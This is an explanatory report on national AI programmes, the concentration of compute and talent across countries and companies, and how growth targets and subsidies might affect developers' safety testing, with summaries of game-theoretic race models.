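# National AI programmes, the concentration of compute and talent, and incentives for safety testing

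## What national AI programmes, growth targets and safety testing are

A national AI programme is a government's coordinated use of money, computing power, land, electricity, visas, procurement or rules to build artificial intelligence capability at home. Officials usually attach growth targets, which are stated goals for economic output, investment, AI adoption or capability that others can use to judge the programme. Safety testing measures what dangerous things a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Developers do most of this testing themselves. A government pushing for growth from AI may also change, on purpose or by accident, how much testing developers do. No study appears to have isolated that effect, so the evidence has to come from looking at each part of it separately.

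Much of the money goes into compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs) that developers use to train and run models. Compute and skilled people are both highly concentrated, meaning that a few holders have most of the total. Concentration between countries and within a country can move in opposite directions. For example, a state that buys chips for one favoured company narrows the gap with foreign rivals but widens the gap between that company and others at home.

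Many programmes are called sovereign AI. Definitions vary, but here the term means infrastructure or models that a state backs to depend less on foreign suppliers. According to an analysis from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, real national systems are hybrids, with domestic control over some layers and foreign suppliers for the rest.

### The instruments

Strategy documents are a weak guide to what a government is doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, maps which countries have published one but treats the result as a record of intent and not of progress. Instruments are easier to check. Seven of them recur:

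- Chip purchases: South Korea's science ministry committed about 1.46 trillion won (some $1.1 billion) to 13,000 GPUs, which three domestic cloud companies operate, according to the OECD.
- Compute grants: Sovereign AI, a British state fund for AI start-ups, offers each company up to 1 million GPU hours on public supercomputers, the UK government says, which is about six weeks on 1,000 GPUs.
- Equity stakes: the same fund made its first equity investment in Callosum, an AI infrastructure start-up, as Public Sector Executive reported.
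- Power and planning priority: the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) is a package of reforms for data centres in chosen areas, and the UK government expected it to cut the wait for electricity by up to five years.
- Visas: for up to ten hires at each company it backs, Sovereign AI covers costs that Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts at £3,000 to £14,000 a person.
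- Procurement: Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the policy site Lawfare, notes US defence contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- Relaxed rules: a US executive order of December 2025 seeks to limit state AI laws in favour of what it terms a "minimally burdensome" national framework, as Stanford HAI records.

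Governments often offer several kinds of support for AI companies together. The British fund Sovereign AI, in *Investment beyond the cash* (2026), advertises investment along with visas, supercomputer time, routes into procurement and help with data access and regulation. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one kind of support, because a company that wants the supercomputer time gets the regulatory help too.

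This list is wider than the strictest published definition. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a database of government projects. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if it has both a formal document behind it, such as a law, contract or agreement, and a material public contribution. If the project's budget is disclosed, it must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models or data. CNAS excludes verbal endorsements, regulation without investment, contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf AI, and everything in the United States and China. These exclusions are sensible for counting what states build but less so for studying incentives, since a government can change what a developer stands to gain by waiving a rule or awarding a large contract, without building anything.

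In August, CNAS (2026) reported that infrastructure made up 80 per cent of sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months. The figure is a share of projects, not of money, and it gives little indication of who ends up using the infrastructure.

### Four kinds of target

Output targets are goals for production, productivity or jobs. A minister told the UK Parliament that a Growth Zone in North Wales would create 3,450 local jobs, and legislators and voters can hold ministers to a number like that. But output takes time to appear and is hard to attribute to AI.

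The UK government said its Growth Zone reforms would bring in up to £100 billion of additional investment, and it set up a delivery unit to serve investors and speed up the zones. The officials responsible for meeting such a target are also the ones who court companies, and they can show results quickly by pointing to announcements made long before construction begins. CNAS warns that announced projects may be badly delayed or never built.

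Adoption targets put the users of AI under scrutiny. In 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, asked their ministers to explore investments "for accelerating public sector AI adoption", as quoted by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Departments and agencies are accountable for this kind of progress, and in some countries local officials are too. CSET notes that fast adoption can matter more than sovereignty for states behind the technological frontier. A government with that priority may buy a foreign model that somebody else has tested.

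Capability-rank targets are goals to reach a certain rank among countries in AI. South Korea wants to be among the world's top three AI powers, as the news site WOWTALE (2025) reported. Vietnam's 2021 strategy, which the London think tank Chatham House describes, aims for the top four in South-East Asia's ASEAN bloc by 2030. Heads of government and their technology advisers are responsible for these goals. Rank depends on what rivals do, so no fixed level of achievement is enough to meet the target. There is also no agreed way to measure rank, so officials use what they can count. In TechRepublic's *Nvidia to Supply South Korea With Over 260,000 AI Chips*, a South Korean presidential secretary bases a claim to third place worldwide on 300,000 GPUs, citing the chief executive of Nvidia, the company selling the chips.

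Of the four types of target, rank targets seem the most likely to discourage testing, because a rank rewards whoever has the most capable model on a given date. This is an inference from how the targets work. An adoption target could encourage testing if hospitals or ministries refuse to buy untested systems.

### What testing uses up

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Most of the large ones publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on what they test for and what they do when a result crosses a risk threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates models, compares twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set out when or how often testing happens. Seven commit the developer to elicitation, which means working to draw out everything a model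 can do before scoring it.

Much of the expense of testing comes from elicitation. Testers may train a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, fine-tune it for the task, connect it to tools and software that let it act in many steps, and give it extra computing time per answer. This takes chips and skilled engineers that the developer could otherwise use for the next model. Some tests also need outside specialists. Anthropic ran trials of how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks. An external evaluator, such as a government institute or an independent research group, depends on the developer for access to the model, sometimes including the version that does not refuse harmful requests.

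The frameworks differ, but put together they give a fairly typical path from training to release:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through or at the end of training, and runs quick automated tests on it. Meta starts with a first checkpoint.
2. Staff decide whether the model needs full testing. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic did so if the model counted as "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, by a measure equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated.
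3. Engineers prepare the test version, and evaluators run the longer tests, usually on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.
4. The company compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development for one at "Critical".
5. Testers attack the safeguards. xAI, for one, wants its system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries.
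6. Executives decide on release, and the cycle starts again with major updates. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

The testing window is the time between when testers get the model and the decision that their results should inform. It comes at the end of the schedule, so earlier delays shorten it. If training finishes two weeks late and the launch date doesn't change, the testers lose two weeks.

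METR points out that a test without dedicated elicitation may significantly underestimate what a model can do. A rushed test that skimps on elicitation is therefore biased towards finding the model safe, and a developer can learn less about the model without breaking any rule in its framework. Anthropic's policy, for example, asked what researchers could draw out of a model "when given enough resources" to stand in for realistic attackers, and it was up to the company to judge how much was enough.

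### From a target to a test

A target may affect safety testing in three steps. It changes what officials reward, their choices change the support a developer gets or the rules it faces, and the developer then changes the time, staff, compute or access it gives to testing. Any of these steps may not happen, and the last could increase testing rather than reduce it, since a government could pay for testing or make it a condition of support.

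The second link looks weak in some cases. Many beneficiaries do not train frontier models, so they have little testing of this kind to cut. For the largest developers, direct state money can be small relative to revenue. On Kraus's figures from August 2025, Anthropic was reportedly earning over $333 million a month, so the maximum value of its defence contract came to less than three weeks' revenue. A government probably has more influence over such a company through rules, electricity and planning permission than through a contract. State support matters much more to a start-up that cannot otherwise afford six weeks on 1,000 GPUs.

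Competition for customers, pressure from investors, and the rising cost of tests could also cause the same reduction in safety testing without government involvement, though each would leave different evidence.

If competition is causing developers to test less, testing should shrink around rivals' launches, equally in countries with and without targets. If investor pressure is the cause, testing should shrink before funding rounds and stock-market listings, and more in start-ups that depend on outside capital than in companies that pay for models out of existing profits. If rising costs are the cause, developers should first cut expensive tests, those with human participants or long multi-step tasks, and keep running cheap automated ones. A subsidy for testing should then bring the expensive tests back. If a national target is the cause, testing should change most among developers that depend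 on the programme, and the changes should follow an award, an official deadline or a new rule. Researchers could compare developers that won state support with similarly strong applicants that were turned away. A document would be better evidence, such as a grant agreement that ties payment to release dates and has no milestone for tests.

Simple before-and-after comparisons are inadequate because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT prompted both governments and companies to act. CNAS starts its database in December 2022 to capture the wave of state investment that followed. According to Kraus, Google also declared a "code red" and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in the months after the release.

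Companies also influence governments. France proposed bringing general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, then, about eighteen months later, joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation. By then France had a promising developer, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Mistral's interests may have shaped French policy before that policy could have any effect on the company. The explanations also overlap, because a subsidy that brings a new rival into the market would look like ordinary competition in the data, even though the programme caused it.

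### How official language changed, 2023 to 2026

Governments' public statements bear on the first link, between targets and what officials reward. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park and named it the AI Safety Summit. The same year, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct. According to Kraus, the code heavily emphasised reducing risk and covered testing for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. The G7's 2024 texts discussed benefits alongside risks.

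The tone changed at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance said there that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025). The summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI drew 60 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, according to Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025). Within days, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its testing institute. In June, the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which Kraus found did not contain the word "safety". The statement focused mainly on strain on power grids and the risk of being left out of the technology.

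Stanford HAI lists what seems to be the same G7 declaration as a commitment to coordinate on AI safety and risk management. That is hard to reconcile with Kraus's count, or with the finding by Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, that the discussions mostly left out the governance of leading models. Kraus's reading is safer because he worked from the text itself.

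The G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026 showed a real but incomplete shift towards prosperity. The leaders invited AI executives to lunch, and their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They did call for safer digital services for children. The news report *Trump's AI kill switch rankles G7 summit* quotes the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as saying "We test planes before flying them", and describes President Macron of France as seeing a greater need for regulation.

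The G7 texts are weak evidence about developers because diplomats negotiate them and they cover neither China nor South Korea. Kraus also reports that some US Republicans hear "safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, so a drafter might drop the word and keep the substance. He attributes the change to a mix of the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical rivalry, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success, and growth targets are at most one part of that explanation.

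Developers, by contrast, made more written commitments to safety. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Six months earlier, the G7 leaders had issued a statement on AI that did not include the word "safety".

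## How compute, money and skilled people are distributed

The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to a widely quoted estimate. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses this estimate to argue that no mid-sized economy can build frontier AI alone.

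The numbers are for May 2025 and come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends. The exact shares were 74.5 per cent for the United States, 14.1 for China and 4.8 for the EU, followed by Norway at 1.8 and Japan at 1.4. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the public page of the think tank's project index, puts the United States and China together at 90 per cent, but it cites the same Epoch data, so the two publications don't corroborate each other.

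### Where the chips are

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by searching company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of notable AI models for large clusters of AI chips. They included a cluster if, when it started running, it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. They then added up the theoretical peak performance of the clusters in each country.

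The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of all AI compute, and the coverage is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that it includes about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China, under 4 per cent of Google's own TPU chips and almost none of the custom chips of Amazon, Microsoft or Meta. Epoch AI also warns that a country's share could easily be off by five percentage points or more. Such an error would barely alter the American lead, but it could wipe out or double the EU's share. China's share in the data climbed to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 before falling back, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that really happened. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

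The size of the gap between American and Chinese computing power also depends on the unit. In 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in AI training, American clusters had about five times the performance of Chinese ones in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues also measure the gap in H100-equivalents, which express peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs. They count 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly eight to one. This conversion uses 8-bit arithmetic where a chip supports it, so it favours countries with newer chips.

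Two later estimates don't rely on finding individual clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate which country chips end up in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tracks sales to the companies that own the chips, wherever they keep them.

| Method | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | 74.5% | 14.1% |
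| Customs and production data, by destination | since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Chip sales, by owner | end of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

Much of the disagreement about China's share comes from what each method counts. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million, so including the median would raise China's share from about 5 per cent to 8 or 9 per cent, close to the customs figure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11 per cent from the same ownership data by measuring electrical power instead of computing speed, presumably because chips in China do less work per watt.

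Other counts are weaker measures of AI capability. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a small server hall and a site with 200,000 GPUs each count as one. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips in those buildings, so chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than data centres are, and countries' shares of data centres do not reflect this.

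### Who owns the chips and who uses them

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues could find, and companies owned less than 40 per cent. By 2025, companies owned about 80 per cent, governments and universities owned about 15 per cent, and the rest was in mixed ownership. The actual shift is probably larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The largest known public system, El Capitan in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI runs in Memphis. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion.

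Some of these private systems receive state support. Pilz and colleagues class a private project as mixed only if a government paid for more than 25 per cent of it. A data centre with a 20 per cent subsidy, cheap land and a priority grid connection would count as private, so the ownership split is a poor measure of how much national programmes contribute.

The shift also affects who can test models. University researchers have traditionally tested models independently, and they can still rent chips from cloud companies. But Pilz and colleagues note that academics may be unable to afford more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, which leaves them working on smaller and weaker models.

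Ownership has also become more concentrated among companies. The combined share of the world's AI compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. (Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centre fleets.) Google alone had about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

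The developers that train frontier models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
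| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world's total. The rest serves other cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

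These figures cover everything the developers do with their chips, including answering users' queries. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Safety tests have to use part of the research share, and a developer with a fast-growing customer base has a commercial reason to protect the compute that serves users.

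Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. State money may therefore matter more to a Chinese developer than to an American one, although several of the Chinese companies may also have income from other businesses.

### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS's index is the main source here for countries other than the United States and China. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026), which presents version 2.0 of the data from August, counts 184 projects in 67 countries, while the index page lists 185. The index leaves out the United States and China because its purpose is to track what other governments build, though CNAS may add them later. Its percentages are therefore shares of activity outside the two countries that have most of the compute.

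The best-known finding of the CNAS index is that the Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 per cent of publicly disclosed investment. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone have nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, and the ten largest spenders have about 90 per cent. These figures do not measure computing power. Projects are spread much more widely. The ten countries with the most projects have nearly 40 per cent of them. India leads with 11, and 40 per cent of the countries in the index have just one.

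The investment totals are imprecise because CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, which its sources don't reliably separate. The totals also omit the cost of any project with no published budget. A project's budget is also a poor guide to how many chips it has. CNAS lists a government cloud in Abu Dhabi at $3.54 billion, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost about $35,000 a chip, and at that price $3.54 billion would buy around 100,000 chips. Blackwell chips are newer and cost more, but not 25 times more, so most of the budget must pay for something else or for chips that have yet to arrive.

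Project counts are also biased. When European countries share a programme, CNAS lists the programme once and adds a separate entry for each country that hosts a facility. This is reasonable for a catalogue, but it raises Europe's count relative to a region where one government signs one very large contract.

Sovereign projects also send a good deal of money to American companies. CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve a US company, so at least half of all these projects depend on American technology in some way. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, though some of those may not have named their suppliers.

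### The Gulf states

All six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council are trying to build AI domestically as well as adopt it, according to the Middle East Institute. State-backed entities lead the largest projects, which are in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Baker Institute (2026) lists committed political leaders, vast capital reserves and cheap electricity among their advantages. The projects below come from Epoch AI's cluster records, except for the Abu Dhabi government cloud, which is in CNAS's index.

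| Project | Size and date | Owner or builder | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW, planned for 2030 | G42, an Emirati AI company, builds it | US companies and G42 |
| Stargate UAE, inside that campus | 1,000 MW, planned for about 2029 | Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture | OpenAI |
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | over 4,000 GPUs, running | a government department, with Oracle as operator | government and regulated industries |
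| Humain, Saudi Arabia | up to 500 MW, planned for 2030 | Humain, in mixed public and private ownership | uncertain |
| DataVolt campus at Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1,500 MW, perhaps 2031 | DataVolt, a private company | uncertain |

Nearly all of this capacity is planned. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes the Stargate site as the UAE's largest data centre and still under construction. In the May 2025 data, neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was among the top five holders, so each had less than Japan's 1.4 per cent. The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025), however, reports a ranking by TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, that puts the UAE second and Saudi Arabia third in the world, with a UAE power capacity of 6,400 MW. TRG used Epoch's dataset, and the most likely explanation is that it counted planned sites as if they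 existed. It may also have counted some of them twice, since the dataset lists the 1,000 MW Stargate site separately from the 5,000 MW campus around it.

The plans may also shrink. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, doubts that Saudi data centres can rent out enough GPU capacity, because American frontier developers have committed most of their training compute elsewhere through 2027. It also argues that the Saudi state can cover the gap between electricity tariffs and the real cost of power while data centres use 1 per cent of the country's energy, but that the subsidy could strain the budget at 11 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the war in Iran could also slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment if a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz dragged on.

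A data centre's location is weak evidence of who controls the models inside it. OpenAI is to use Stargate UAE, so it would presumably still decide which models run there and what testing they get first. Oracle operates the government cloud, which serves public bodies and may never train a frontier model. Gulf money also funds data centres outside the region. Epoch AI records a planned 1,000 MW campus in France, with French and Emirati investment, whose expected user is the French developer Mistral. A table of country shares would count that campus as French.

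Chip supply gives the United States leverage over these projects, which it has used to set conditions. Pilz and colleagues note that the United States could also block access to chips if foreign projects threatened its dominance in compute. According to Common Ground Insight's newsletter *Left off the chart*, G42 removed Huawei equipment from its data centres and sold its Chinese technology holdings to get American chips. Buyers must state how they will use the chips, keep them secure and keep sanctioned parties away from them. The UAE must also build a data centre in the United States for each one it builds at home.

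Every condition on that list concerns either China's access to the chips or American investment. None requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The list comes from a newsletter, which is weak evidence of what state agreements contain, and the contracts may include more. Still, it shows that a supplier can attach demanding conditions to chips and have a buyer accept them, which is relevant to any proposal to make support depend on testing. Security rules do help with safety in one way, by making it harder to steal a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned.

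### Skilled people

There is much less data on people. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. That would include somebody born in Canada who has spent twenty years at a company in California. The figure fits the memo's argument that other countries could call researchers home, but it doesn't show where those researchers work now. People with long careers who publish openly also tend to be cited more, so the list probably misses many of the engineers who run large training jobs inside companies.

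American companies helped develop 338 of 476 notable AI models and trained 18 of the 25 largest, according to Pilz and colleagues. These counts are indirect evidence of how resources are distributed, and a company's staff may work outside its home country. Google DeepMind, for example, is American-owned but has its headquarters in London.

A similar proxy exists for the move of researchers from universities to industry. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023. This is consistent with the chip data, since a researcher who wants to train at scale now has to go where the clusters are. But it does not measure how many people left, because the share would fall even if no professor changed jobs, as long as companies built more large models than before.

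Recruitment schemes look small next to these shifts. At ten hires per company, the British fund would have to back a hundred companies before its visa offer reached a thousand people. The CNAS index can't show where researchers on the Gulf projects come from, because it records the country of each partner company but not who works on a project.

A shortage of skilled people may nonetheless limit national AI programmes more than a shortage of compute. Abecassis and colleagues argued in November 2025 that companies like Meta had struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute, partly because they lacked enough leading researchers. If they are right, a government that buys chips without attracting people will probably not get a frontier developer, so it will have little frontier testing to speed up or slow down. A favoured company that hires a country's few specialists may also leave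 the country's universities and testing institutes short of evaluators.

### Spreading compute abroad, concentrating it at home

Whether national programmes concentrate resources depends on whether one compares countries or companies, and on who ends up owning the chips. In an invented example, Country A has three companies with 300 units of compute each, and Country B has ten companies with 10 units each, so B has 100 of the world's 1,000 units. B's government then arranges for 100 new units to be installed in the country, in one of three ways.

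| | World compute located in B | World compute owned by A's three companies | Largest B company's share of all B-owned compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| All 100 units go to one B company | 18% | 82% | 55% |
| Each B company gets 10 units | 18% | 82% | 10% |
| A company from A owns the new units | 18% | 91% | 10% |

In all three cases, B's share of world compute rises from 10 to 18 per cent, so its officials could report the same success. If one national champion gets all the new compute, compute becomes less concentrated between countries but far more concentrated inside B. An equal split avoids the increase inside B, but the ten companies, with 20 units each, may all be too small to train a frontier model. If the owner is foreign, the programme slightly increases the concentration it may have been meant to reduce.

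Real programmes mix these forms. South Korea's GPU purchase, shared among three cloud companies, resembles the champion case unless many developers get time on the chips. Britain's grants of GPU hours to start-ups are closer to the equal split, and Stargate UAE is closer to foreign ownership.

There is no sign in the world totals so far that national programmes have spread compute among more companies. The five American hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while governments were launching sovereign projects at a growing rate. The programmes probably didn't cause that rise. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth of private clusters to a cycle of commercial investment in which better systems attracted users and users attracted more money.

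The pressures on safety testing depend on who receives the chips. If a government gives them all to one company, it needs that company to deliver in order to meet its target, so a delay for testing would set both back. If it splits them among ten small companies, no single delay matters much, but each company has fewer people and chips to spare for tests. If a foreign developer uses them, its own release schedule probably matters more than the host country's target, and the host may have little say over the schedule or the tests.

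## What race models predict about subsidies and safety spending

Whether it is safer to give a country's new chips to one company or to ten depends partly on how developers compete. Researchers have studied this competition with race models, in which rival developers divide resources between reaching a powerful technology first and making it safe. They solve these models by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. The models treat safety as one quantity, without separating testing from safeguards or research, so applying them to testing means assuming that it grows or shrinks along with the other two.

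### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

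Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the cut makes those wins riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects are equal at s = μ/(en). Teams choose that safety level, or full safety if it is 1 or more. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

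More information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. In the last case, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a larger lead lets it be more careful.

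A government that lifts its national champion from far behind the leader to just behind could make the race more dangerous, even if the champion never wins. With e at 0.8, for example, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. Aiming for a rank, such as a place in the top three, may also raise e, because it gives a government a reason to treat a foreign success as its own failure. Both points are inferences from the model, which does not include governments.

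Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak team is to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the result on information to the extreme assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause harm. If luck plays a larger part, making capabilities public is often safer than each team knowing only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. If losing teams can also cause harm, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others' safety work.

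### The number of firms and the resources of each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but slows the firm down.

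Dividing an industry's existing chips and other resources among more firms makes the race faster and riskier. Each firm faces more rivals that might finish first, so it puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, because the risk of doom outweighs the chance of the prize. The firms still race, because doom would affect them whether or not they took part. As Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She and her colleagues see this as one explanation for why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development.

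Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on the same critical number: the extra resources lower the risk if there are fewer firms than that, and raise it if there are more.

A likely reason, inferred from the set-up, is that extra resources change the value of staying in the race. If AGI has positive expected value, faster progress makes a place in the race more valuable, even for a firm that isn't ahead today. The firm then has less to gain from rushing and can use some of the new chips for safety. If the expected value is negative, faster progress brings the loss closer for everyone and only the prize compensates for it, so the firm uses the new chips to go faster.

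A grant of compute to every domestic developer could have opposite effects in two markets with the same technology. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources to work on both safety and new capabilities. Many national programmes support developers without limiting their number.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a cautious public entrant, a government project designed for safety instead of speed. In some conditions, such a project can improve the outcome by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful, even though adding a competitor would normally increase the pressure on everyone. A state-backed developer ordered to catch up with foreign rivals would not count as a cautious entrant.

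### Cheaper compute, for everyone or for one developer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the price of chips in its model. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B × Xp^β, where Xp is the compute used for performance, B is the developer's productivity and β measures how fast performance grows with compute. Safety is s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ), where Xs is the compute used for safety, A is the developer's productivity in safety, α measures how fast safety grows with Xs, and θ measures how fast safety falls as performance rises.

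The important term is θ, which is positive if more capable systems are harder to make safe and negative if they are easier. When θ is positive, each gain in performance undoes some of the safety work.

A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. Its chance of causing no disaster is s/(1 + s). In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster on its own, and a disaster eliminates the prize and may cause further losses for every developer.

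With identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. To see why, suppose a developer doubles both kinds of compute, which multiplies safety by 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, safety rises by about 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 but falls by about 16 per cent when θ is 1.5, even though the developer has spent twice as much on safety. A government that judges its subsidy by safety spending alone could therefore conclude that the subsidy had improved safety when it had reduced it.

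A large enough subsidy to one developer, by contrast, makes the chance of a safe outcome approach 1, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, a moderate subsidy makes safety worse, because it mostly helps the developer race. The result also assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer or government that wanted better AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance even with no rival left.

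Whom to subsidise also depends on θ, which measures how much harder capability makes safety. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halve the price of compute for whichever gets the subsidy. At moderate values of θ, subsidising the stronger developer works best, because a longer lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. At higher values, giving no subsidy is best. At low values, subsidising the weaker developer can be better, because helping the stronger one would push its rival to cut corners on safety.

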